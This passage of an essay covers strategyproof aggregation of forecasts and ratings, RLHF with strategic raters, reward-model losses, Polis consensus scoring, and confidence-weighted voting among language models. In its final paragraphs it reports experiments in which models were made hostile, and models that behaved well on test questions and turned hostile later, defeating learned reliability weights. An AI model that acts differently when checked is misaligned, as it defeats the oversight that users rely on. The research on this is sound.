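For three or more outcomes with a natural order, Laraki and Varloot apply a median at each threshold. Suppose three residents forecast how many passengers the bus will carry each night. The system applies a median to their probabilities for fewer than 20 passengers, then for fewer than 40, then for fewer than 60. From the results, it works out a probability for each range of passenger numbers.

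| | Under 20 | 20–39 | 40–59 | 60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Chloe | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Ana | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Plain average | 27% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| Middlemost rule | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Proportional rule | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |

The middlemost rule takes the plain median at each threshold, and the proportional rule applies the yes-or-no rule described above. Both are level-strategyproof, so nobody can bring the combined probability at any threshold closer to their own by lying. This holds even if people don't know which threshold the city will use.

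The guarantee covers people who want the combined forecast to be as close as possible to their own and who measure closeness by the probabilities at the thresholds. By that measure, someone who is sure there will be fewer than 20 passengers finds a forecast of 20–39 less wrong than one of 60 or more. If they compared the bands one by one instead, they would find both forecasts equally wrong.

Ben may not fit this description. If he dislikes the bus and wants the forecast to be as low as possible, he will say it has no chance of covering its costs, whatever he believes. The rule doesn't prevent this, but it limits the effect on the forecast. Suppose Ana says 90%, Ben honestly says 40% and Chloe says 20%. The yes-or-no rule gives 40%, and Ben can lower this to 33% by saying 0% instead. With a plain average, the same change would lower the result from 50% to 37%.

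These rules also have drawbacks. In the table, the middlemost rule copies Chloe's forecast exactly, because hers lies between the other two at every threshold. If two experts were certain of one outcome and a third was certain of another, the third expert's view would not affect the result. The proportional rule would give those two outcomes probabilities of two thirds and one third. In the table, however, it gives 40–59 passengers no chance, although all three residents think that range is possible.

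Laraki and Varloot don't consider this flaw serious if the decision depends only on a threshold, such as when a city chooses between a small bus and a large one based on whether there will be at least 40 passengers. They also prove that if the combined probability of each event depends only on people's probabilities for that event, the only level-strategyproof rules are dictatorships.

Laraki and Varloot use the proportional rule to let voters express doubt on a ballot. A nurse could say that the night bus has an even chance of being "great" or "terrible" for her, instead of ticking the middle of a scale. The system combines voters' probabilities for each option and ranks the options by median grade. The method is only partly strategyproof. If a voter prefers the option with the lower median grade and gives it better odds at every level, she may be able to raise its grade or lower the other's,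 but not both.

### Strategic raters in AI training

People who rate a language model's answers may also exaggerate to change how it behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate how much each rater values each feature of an answer. One such method adds up these estimates across raters and trains the model towards the highest total. Raters only choose between pairs of answers, but the method treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference. A rater can therefore overstate a preference by always choosing the same kind of answer.

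A version of their example with round numbers has ten raters, and no rater's weight on a feature can exceed 10. Nine raters care only about accuracy and the tenth cares only about humour, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about emoji. The model can give one of two answers, which have these scores:

| | Accuracy | Humour | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

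If everyone is honest, A's total value is 9 × 10 = 90 and B's is 0.1. But if the tenth rater pretends to care only about emoji, with a weight of 10, B's apparent total rises to 100 and the model learns to give B. The tenth rater gains 0.1, and the other nine lose everything they valued.

A fully strategyproof method can also do badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case. One bad case is again a group whose members have different favourites but share a second choice. If ten raters value their favourite at 1 and the second choice at almost 1, the second choice gives a total of almost 10. But given the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method will typically get only about 1. The loss would be far smaller if the raters mostly agreed.

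Their own proposal avoids this worst case by restricting the problem. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weight on each feature from that rater's choices.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Find each feature's median weight across raters, allowing for every value within the margins.
4. Work out the lowest total value that each possible way of behaving could have, given those medians, and train the model towards the behaviour for which this figure is highest.

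The last step makes the method pessimistic, so it avoids behaviour that looks good only because there is little data about it. In the example, if the estimates are accurate, the median weight is 1 for accuracy and 0 for emoji whatever the tenth rater does, so the model learns to give A.

The guarantee assumes that the value of an answer to each rater is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model can change each feature without affecting the others. The best behaviour is then to maximise every feature with a positive median weight and minimise every feature with a negative one. Only the signs of the medians matter, so raters in effect vote yes or no on each feature separately.

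A rater can gain by lying when features conflict. Suppose the model must choose between an accurate answer and a short one. The accurate answer scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, and the short one scores 0 and 12. Three raters give accuracy weights of 2, 1 and 1, and brevity weights of 1, 3 and 0. Both medians are 1, so the short answer wins by 12 to 10. But the first rater values the accurate answer at 20 and the short one at 12. If this rater falsely reports a brevity weight of 0, the median brevity weight falls to 0 and the accurate answer wins.

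Even when the assumptions hold, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the medians. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so four times as many comparisons would halve it. The comparisons also have to cover every way the model might behave, including bad ones, because a liar could push the model towards any of them.

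Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the result approaches the best possible total as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. That depends on the median weight being close to the average, which is a reasonable assumption if people's weights are spread evenly around the middle, but not if a minority cares far more than everyone else.

Another way to stop raters exaggerating is to record only which of two answers each rater prefers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is strategyproof if a separate vote settles each question and extra votes for an answer never count against it. The model assumes that values are weighted sums of features, but not that the features are independent. Any weights on the raters must be fixed before they report.

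One version is a random dictatorship that draws a new person for each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model that varies its answers can give everyone the same average benefit, or come as close to it as developers like. They also show that ordinary training on pooled ratings comes close to this when raters choose consistently, so such training is then approximately strategyproof. The emoji example is consistent with this result because it used a different method, which estimated the strength of each rater's preferences and then looked for the behaviour with the highest total.

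### Limiting what a group can gain

Pooled ratings are easier to manipulate if the model always gives the answer with the highest score. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers. Of the raters, 30% rank them A, B, C; 45% rank them B, A, C; and 25% rank them C, A, B.

Without further adjustments, standard training favours the answer whose shares of support in head-to-head comparisons add up to the highest total. In an example with three answers, A gets 55% against B and 75% against C, so it scores 1.30, compared with 1.20 for B and 0.50 for C. But if B's supporters pretend to like A least, A's score falls to 0.85 and B wins, so 45% of the raters determine the model's answer every time.

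Kim and colleagues instead use each answer's worst head-to-head result. Raters who like an answer best prefer it in every comparison, so their share can't be larger than that result. The model then gives the answers with probabilities in proportion to their worst results:

| | Worst result, honest | Chance, honest | Worst result after the lie | Chance after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 44% | 30% | 30% |
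| B | 45% | 36% | 45% | 45% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

B's supporters still gain by lying, but they raise B's chance only from 36% to 45%, which is their true share of the raters. Kim and colleagues call this kind of protection population-bounded manipulability. Their method guarantees that if a share w of raters like an answer best, their lies can't raise its chance above

(1 + w)/2.

That limit is loose, since it allows a group with 1% of the raters to reach 50.5%. A tighter limit is u/(u + 1 − w), where u is the answer's worst honest result, and it gives 45% in the example. If a group with 1% of the raters favoured an answer whose worst honest result was 40%, lying could raise that answer's chance to at most 29%.

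A random dictatorship would limit every group to exactly its own share. But you can't always tell from head-to-head results how many people like each answer best. In one population, a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, A, C and a third C, A, B. In another, two thirds rank them A, B, C and one third C, B, A. In both, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. But B is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second.

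Kim and colleagues tested their method with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under standard training, a group could raise the chance of its favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points by lying. Under a version of the new method, the average gain was less than 0.1 points. But the new method's most proportional form recommended less popular films. People preferred its recommendation to a randomly chosen film about 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training.

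### What these rules throw away

Suppose every night bus above or below a person's ideal number costs Ben and Chloe €1 each and costs Ana €4. At the median of 40 buses, Ben loses €10 and Ana loses €40, a total of €50. At 50 buses, Ben would lose €20 and Chloe €10, a total of €30. Ignoring how much Ana cares therefore costs the three of them €20. But if the median were weighted by the losses people reported, Ana could claim to lose €4 per bus when she really lost €1.

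A median also ignores differences in precision. Suppose the three residents make independent, unbiased estimates of the number of weekly passengers, with errors that follow a bell curve. Ana's estimate has a standard deviation of 50, and Ben's and Chloe's have 100 each. Averaging the estimates, weighted by precision, gives a standard deviation of 41, while the median gives 53, worse than Ana's estimate alone. Fixed weights help the median only a little, because a weighted median of three answers is either the ordinary median or the answer of whoever holds more than half the weight.

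The loss can reverse a forecast. Under the assumptions of the Bayesian calculation, the residents' honest answers give an 80% chance that the bus will cover its costs. The yes-or-no rule gives 40%, so a city that relied on that rule would probably drop a bus that was likely to cover its costs.

Part of this loss is unavoidable when a city decides on one issue without payments. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022) explains that rules that make honesty the best policy can use only the order of people's preferences, while an efficient decision also depends on how strong those preferences are. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) proves that only a dictatorship can both encourage honesty and be efficient in this sense. The theorem's honesty condition is weaker than strategyproofness, since telling the truth only has to be best on average,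 given what people expect others to report.

Some lotteries can still use strength of preference, if the city accepts that they will sometimes choose badly. Suppose the city picks a resident at random, who rates the best of three bus routes at 1, the worst at 0 and the middle one at a. It then chooses

- the best route with probability (4 − a²)/6,
- the middle route with probability (1 + 2a)/6,
- the worst route with probability (1 − a)²/6.

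If the resident's true value for the middle route is m, the expected value of reporting a is (4 − a² + m + 2am)/6. This is highest when a = m, so the resident does best by reporting honestly, and a resident who values the middle route more gives it a better chance of winning. But even if every resident had the same favourite, that route would win at most two thirds of the time. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) uses a lottery of this type to show that, with three candidates, truthful rules that use strength of preference can have a better worst-case guarantee than any truthful rule based on rankings alone.

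Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that doing what a randomly chosen person wants can lose almost all of the possible benefit when a small group feels strongly and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. When they tested the method on real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, it lost only a limited part of the possible benefit. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what they wanted but differed in how strongly they wanted it. A city night bus that a few nurses need and most taxpayers would mildly prefer not to fund is closer to the worst case.

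## How current AI systems treat confident and hesitant input

Few developers explicitly choose whether to give more weight to confident or hesitant people. In most AI systems, the difference in weight results from a technical detail, such as a training formula, the handling of an "unsure" button or the order in which a prompt lists people.

### Graded answers in reward models

To train a language model on people's preferences, developers usually first train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people will probably like them. Raters compare pairs of answers. If d is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score, the reward model puts the chance that a person would prefer it at

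σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

so d is the log-odds of that preference. Training reduces the loss −log σ(d), which pushes the two scores apart. With this plain loss, a rater who barely prefers an answer pushes as hard as one who finds it far better.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested two ways to use the strength of a preference. Raters said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, which the researchers coded as m = 1, 2 or 3. They compared three losses:

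- plain: −log σ(d)
- margin: −log σ(d − m)
- scaled: −m × log σ(d)

Meta introduced the margin loss for its Llama 2 models in 2023. This loss keeps pushing the two answers' scores apart until the preferred answer is well over m points ahead. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating the comparison m times in the data. The table shows how hard one comparison pushes the scores apart when the preferred answer is already one point ahead.

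| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Scaled | 0.27 | 0.81 |

With the scaled loss, "much better" always counts three times as much as "slightly better". With the margin loss, the ratio is 1.8 when the preferred answer is one point ahead and 6.6 when it is five points ahead.

The scaled loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of how often reward models prefer the better of two answers, against 91.5 for each of the other two losses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the scaled loss again for a dataset of 40,476 comparisons. But the paper also points out that RewardBench had become too easy and contained flaws that could favour some models, so a lead of about one point is weak evidence for the scaled loss and doesn't show that one "much better" should count exactly as much as three of "slightly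 better".

The grades also mix preference strength with preference certainty. Neither dataset let raters call two valid answers equally good, and HelpSteer2 left that option out deliberately to stop raters from avoiding a choice. A rater who can't tell which answer is better therefore has to choose "slightly better", the same grade a rater would choose if certain of a small difference.

HelpSteer2 removes much of the disagreement between raters before training starts. Three to five people rate each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2 keeps the three ratings closest to each other. It drops the pair if those three are more than two points apart. Otherwise it averages the three ratings and rounds the result. A result of zero means the raters had no clear preference overall, and HelpSteer2 leaves those pairs out of training too. They made up 22% of samples.

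Suppose two raters say that answer A is much better and three say that answer B is slightly better. If "much better" counts as 3 and "slightly better" as 1, A leads by 6 to 3. But the three ratings closest to each other all favour B, so the dataset records "B is slightly better" and omits the two strong ratings. If only one rater had strongly preferred A and two had slightly preferred B, the researchers would have dropped the pair. The grades therefore help the reward model learn how large a difference is when raters roughly agree, but they add little weight to a minority's strong preferences.

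How strongly raters state a preference may also depend on who trained them. In HelpSteer3, the general, science and coding ratings came through Scale AI and clustered around "better", while the ratings in languages other than English came through Translated and clustered near zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained raters to score differently, or that the multilingual questions may have been easier, so the responses being compared differed less. In the first case, the scaled loss gives Chinese and Korean comparisons less weight because of how Translated trained its raters.

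### Weights based on raters' behaviour

Other methods weight raters by how they behave instead of by how strongly they answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves, and to questions where the framing easily changes people's answers. This makes sense for careless raters, but someone who is torn between two answers will also contradict themselves. Their choices already largely cancel out, so reducing their weight would count their doubt twice, as it would in the example of the nurse and the night bus.

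*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each rater is and gives the most training weight to comparisons where reliable raters agree. It leaves ties out when measuring agreement, because a tie usually means the rater is unsure or indifferent, not that they disagree with anyone. It still uses ties to estimate which answer people prefer. This seems a sensible way to treat hesitation, but training less on controversial comparisons also means learning less about what minorities want.

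A simpler option is to keep the disagreement in the data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on soft labels, which record how raters split. If three of five raters prefer A, a soft label of 60% changes the plain loss to

−0.6 × log σ(d) − 0.4 × log σ(−d).

Suppose five raters compare answers A and B, and their judgments average to a soft label of 0.6 for A. The training loss is smallest when the reward model scores A above B by d = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, which means it predicts that 60% of people prefer A. A hard label would record only that A won, and training would keep pushing the scores apart. But a soft label can't show whether all five raters were hesitant or three were certain of A and two of B.

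Some evidence supports favouring confident labels when they come from a language model. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters labelled comparisons to train a model ten times larger. The larger model scored 67.7% on a measure called gold reward accuracy when trained on only the 30% of labels the smaller model was most confident about, compared with 65.9% when trained on all of the smaller model's labels and 64.4% when trained on human labels. The confident labels may have done better partly because they covered clearer cases, and human raters' confidence might not work the same way.

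### How Polis counts "unsure"

Public consultations face the same question about hesitant answers. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on each other's. The software sorted people into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then ranked the statements by their group-aware consensus:

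score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2),

where each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group votes "agree". Multiplying the two prevents a large group from simply outvoting a small one. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing rules. That put the cut-off at 0.723.

Because the formula includes only the probability of agreement, an "unsure" vote lowers the score as much as a "disagree" vote. Suppose two statements get these results, and we use the plain shares of votes as the probabilities:

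| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% agree, 10% disagree | 81% agree, 19% disagree | 0.729 |
| Statement B | 90% agree, 10% disagree | 80% agree, 20% unsure | 0.720 |

Statement A meets the cut-off although nearly a fifth of group 2 opposes it, while Statement B misses it with no opposition from that group. If the formula left out the unsure votes, B would score 0.90.

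Requiring active support is a reasonable precaution for rules that will affect everyone. But it means doubt always counts against adding a rule, even if having no rule would be riskier. It also doesn't distinguish between people who are torn, don't care or don't understand the statement, any of whom could choose "pass / unsure". Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own, so some may have passed just to get through the list.

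If one group is half the size of the other and similar shares of both agree with a statement, each vote in the smaller group moves the statement's score twice as much. Once a statement passed the cut-off, its score no longer mattered, so broader support gave it no extra weight. Huang and colleagues mention that developers could instead use the scores to decide how often each principle comes up in training.

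### When a language model does the weighing

A city might skip formulas and ask a language model which plan best serves its residents. The model then has to weigh residents against each other, and those weights can change for no good reason.

In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to score travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They wrote 55 versions of each of 60 plans, changing the presentation but not the content. One plan was for a photographer, a person with limited mobility and someone who wanted to see popular sights. Discussing the three travelers in a different order moved one model's score from 3.5 to 5.5, although that model always gave the same score to identical text.

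The researchers also had this model state a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. The travellers were the same in every version, so their weights should have stayed the same too, but they drifted. The effect on the plan's overall score is

Σ (weight − usual weight) × satisfaction.

If a tenth of the total weight moves from someone with a satisfaction of 0.95 to someone with 0.40, the overall score falls by 0.055. Drift in the weights has no effect when everyone is equally satisfied, so it matters most when people's interests conflict. In groups of eight, drift shifted the score by an average of 14% of the standard deviation between versions of the same plan, compared with 3% in groups of two. It explained only about 5% of the variance in scores for groups of eight, so most of the inconsistency had other causes.

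Zheng and colleagues' solution, DecompR, fixes the weights before the model sees any plan. Each traveller gets a number, d, for how hard their needs are to meet, and the weights are

wᵢ = e^(dᵢ/τ) ÷ Σ e^(dⱼ/τ),

where a higher τ makes the weights more equal. In one illustration, each strict requirement adds 1 to d and each softer wish adds 0.5. Travellers with totals of 5, 1 and 3 then get weights of 67%, 9% and 24% when τ is 2.

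A model trained with DecompR scored 7.07 for how well its plans served the group, compared with 6.50 for one trained with a judge that scored each plan as a whole. Its plans also scored better on fairness. DecompR assesses each traveller separately and uses automatic checks for many requirements, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from fixing the weights.

The formula also gives more weight to people who use assertive language, though Zheng and colleagues designed it to protect people whose needs are hard to meet. If the traveller with two soft wishes rewrites both as strict requirements, their total rises from 1 to 2, and their weight relative to each of the others rises by 65%. Anyone who knew this would have a reason to write "I must" instead of "I'd like to". Fixing the weights before scoring prevents the model from changing them, but people can still exaggerate to raise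 their own.

### Assertive and hedged wording

A language model might favour people who sound confident even when confidence has no explicit weight. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested this with 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. They reworded the wrong answers to sound certain ("It is definitively established that...") and the right ones to sound hesitant ("It is possible that..."). Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The main results don't include the same pairs in neutral wording, so tone may not have caused all of the errors.

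Invented sources reduced accuracy far more. When the wrong answers cited made-up studies and institutions, the three models chose correctly only 78.8%, 51.0% and 71.2% of the time. Warning the models about this kind of bias raised the figures to 90.6%, 74.8% and 82.8%. A city should probably worry more about a resident who cites a transport study that doesn't exist than about one who writes "definitely".

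The effect of an assertive tone also depends on the prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two answers more assertive shifted the judges' verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt. The shift was at most 2 points with the most resistant prompt and 8 to 14 points with the most vulnerable one. The most vulnerable prompt seemed to lead judges to reward an assertive tone as a sign of fluency or authority.

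People may be less swayed by wording than language models are, at least when they have the right answer in front of them. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that language models of the time marked down hedged answers, while human judges' accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 87.0%. That test used only 100 questions.

In all these factual tests, a model that knows the subject can ignore the tone. If two residents disagree about whether a night bus would be worth the noise, the model has no correct answer to check their views against, so tone could matter more. Tone is also a poor guide to how sure people are, as Fu and colleagues' geography game showed.

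### Confidence votes among language models

Researchers have also used stated confidence to weight votes among language models. These experiments measure models' confidence in their answers to questions with known solutions. They don't cover preferences or show how well the same weights would work for human stakeholders.

In one experiment, weighting a model's answers by confidence improved accuracy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answer each question 16 times across eight sets of tasks. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer 3, 2 or 1 according to whether the model called itself "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain" raised this to 75.3%. Using a confidence score from 0 to 10 as the weight raised it to 78.3%.

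*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) found that weighting votes by confidence made almost no difference to accuracy. In 4,500 trials, three different models judged whether claims were true. The models' stated confidence averaged about 83%, but they were right about 73% of the time. A majority vote was right in 73.4% of trials and a confidence-weighted vote in 73.2%.

Overconfidence alone can't explain why the results differ. If every model doubled its stated confidence, all the weights would double and the same answer would win. The number of votes probably matters more. If a system adds up the stated confidence of three voters choosing between two options, one voter can't beat the other two, because each voter should be at least 50% sure of the answer they chose, which gives the other two at least 100% combined. For example, if Ana is 90% sure of one answer and Ben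 and Chloe are each 60% sure of the other, Ana loses by 90 to 120. She would win if the system weighted votes by log-odds instead.

With 16 votes, small differences in confidence can change the result. Nine answers with a score of 6 add up to 54, while seven with a score of 9 add up to 63. Some of the eight task sets also had more than two options, which can split the vote and increase the effect of confidence on the result.

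Models also use the confidence scale differently. If one model answers 16 times, a score of 8 probably means much the same each time, but if three models answer, one model's 8 may be equivalent to another's 6. The weights then partly reflect how high each model usually rates its confidence. Weights also need to vary to be useful. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the numerical scores varied much more than the three verbal levels, which may be why the numerical scores worked better.

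The gain in that experiment could also be smaller than it looks, because the majority vote used answers from a prompt that didn't ask about confidence. In the researchers' tests on other models, asking about confidence did not change accuracy, so this is probably a minor problem. They describe the voting experiment as an illustration and advise checking stated confidence on similar questions before relying on it. Their main results support this advice, since criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all made models state higher confidence and made that confidence a worse guide to the probabilities the models assigned internally.

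### Training models to state confidence better

Developers can train models to report their confidence more accurately. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models using a version of the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident wrong answers. They also trained the models to use each other's confidence in debates, and started some debates with a wider variety of answers. Their methods beat majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions. This suggests that stated confidence can be useful when models are trained to report it accurately and to interpret it.

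Estimating confidence from a model's internal state may work even better than relying on what the model says. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, did this with a small network called a probe. Across several sets of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9 percentage points with the probe and their training method. It was 19 points for a model trained to state its confidence in words, although that model did better on one of the easier sets of mathematics problems. The two models were trained differently, so the probe may not explain the whole difference, and a city can't use a probe on its residents.

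### Learning which models to trust

Stan and Napoletano ignore stated confidence and estimate each model's reliability from about 25 questions with known answers. Their method was right in 75.1% of trials, 1.7 percentage points more than a majority vote. The best of the three models alone was right in 74.4%, which is not statistically distinguishable from the method's result.

The three models had reliabilities of about 74%, 68% and 68%, which correspond to log-odds weights of 1.04, 0.77 and 0.74. If each model had one vote with these weights, the two weaker models together would outvote the strongest, as in a majority vote. The method can do better because it also counts their later responses in the discussion and can enlarge the differences between their reliabilities when this improves its forecasts on the known questions.

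Learned weights help much more when some models are hostile. The researchers instructed one or two of the three models to argue for wrong answers. With one hostile model, a majority vote was right 57% of the time and the learned weights 79%. With two, the figures were 37% and 73%. The learned weights still work because a model that is nearly always wrong gets a negative weight. Claiming more confidence doesn't help a hostile model, because the method never uses stated confidence.

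But the method can fail if a model behaves well on the test questions and turns hostile later. When two models did this, the learned weights produced the right answer only 17% of the time, compared with 37% for a majority vote. Accuracy rose to 45% when a fifth of the test questions came from after the change, so a system that relies on learned weights needs to keep checking them.
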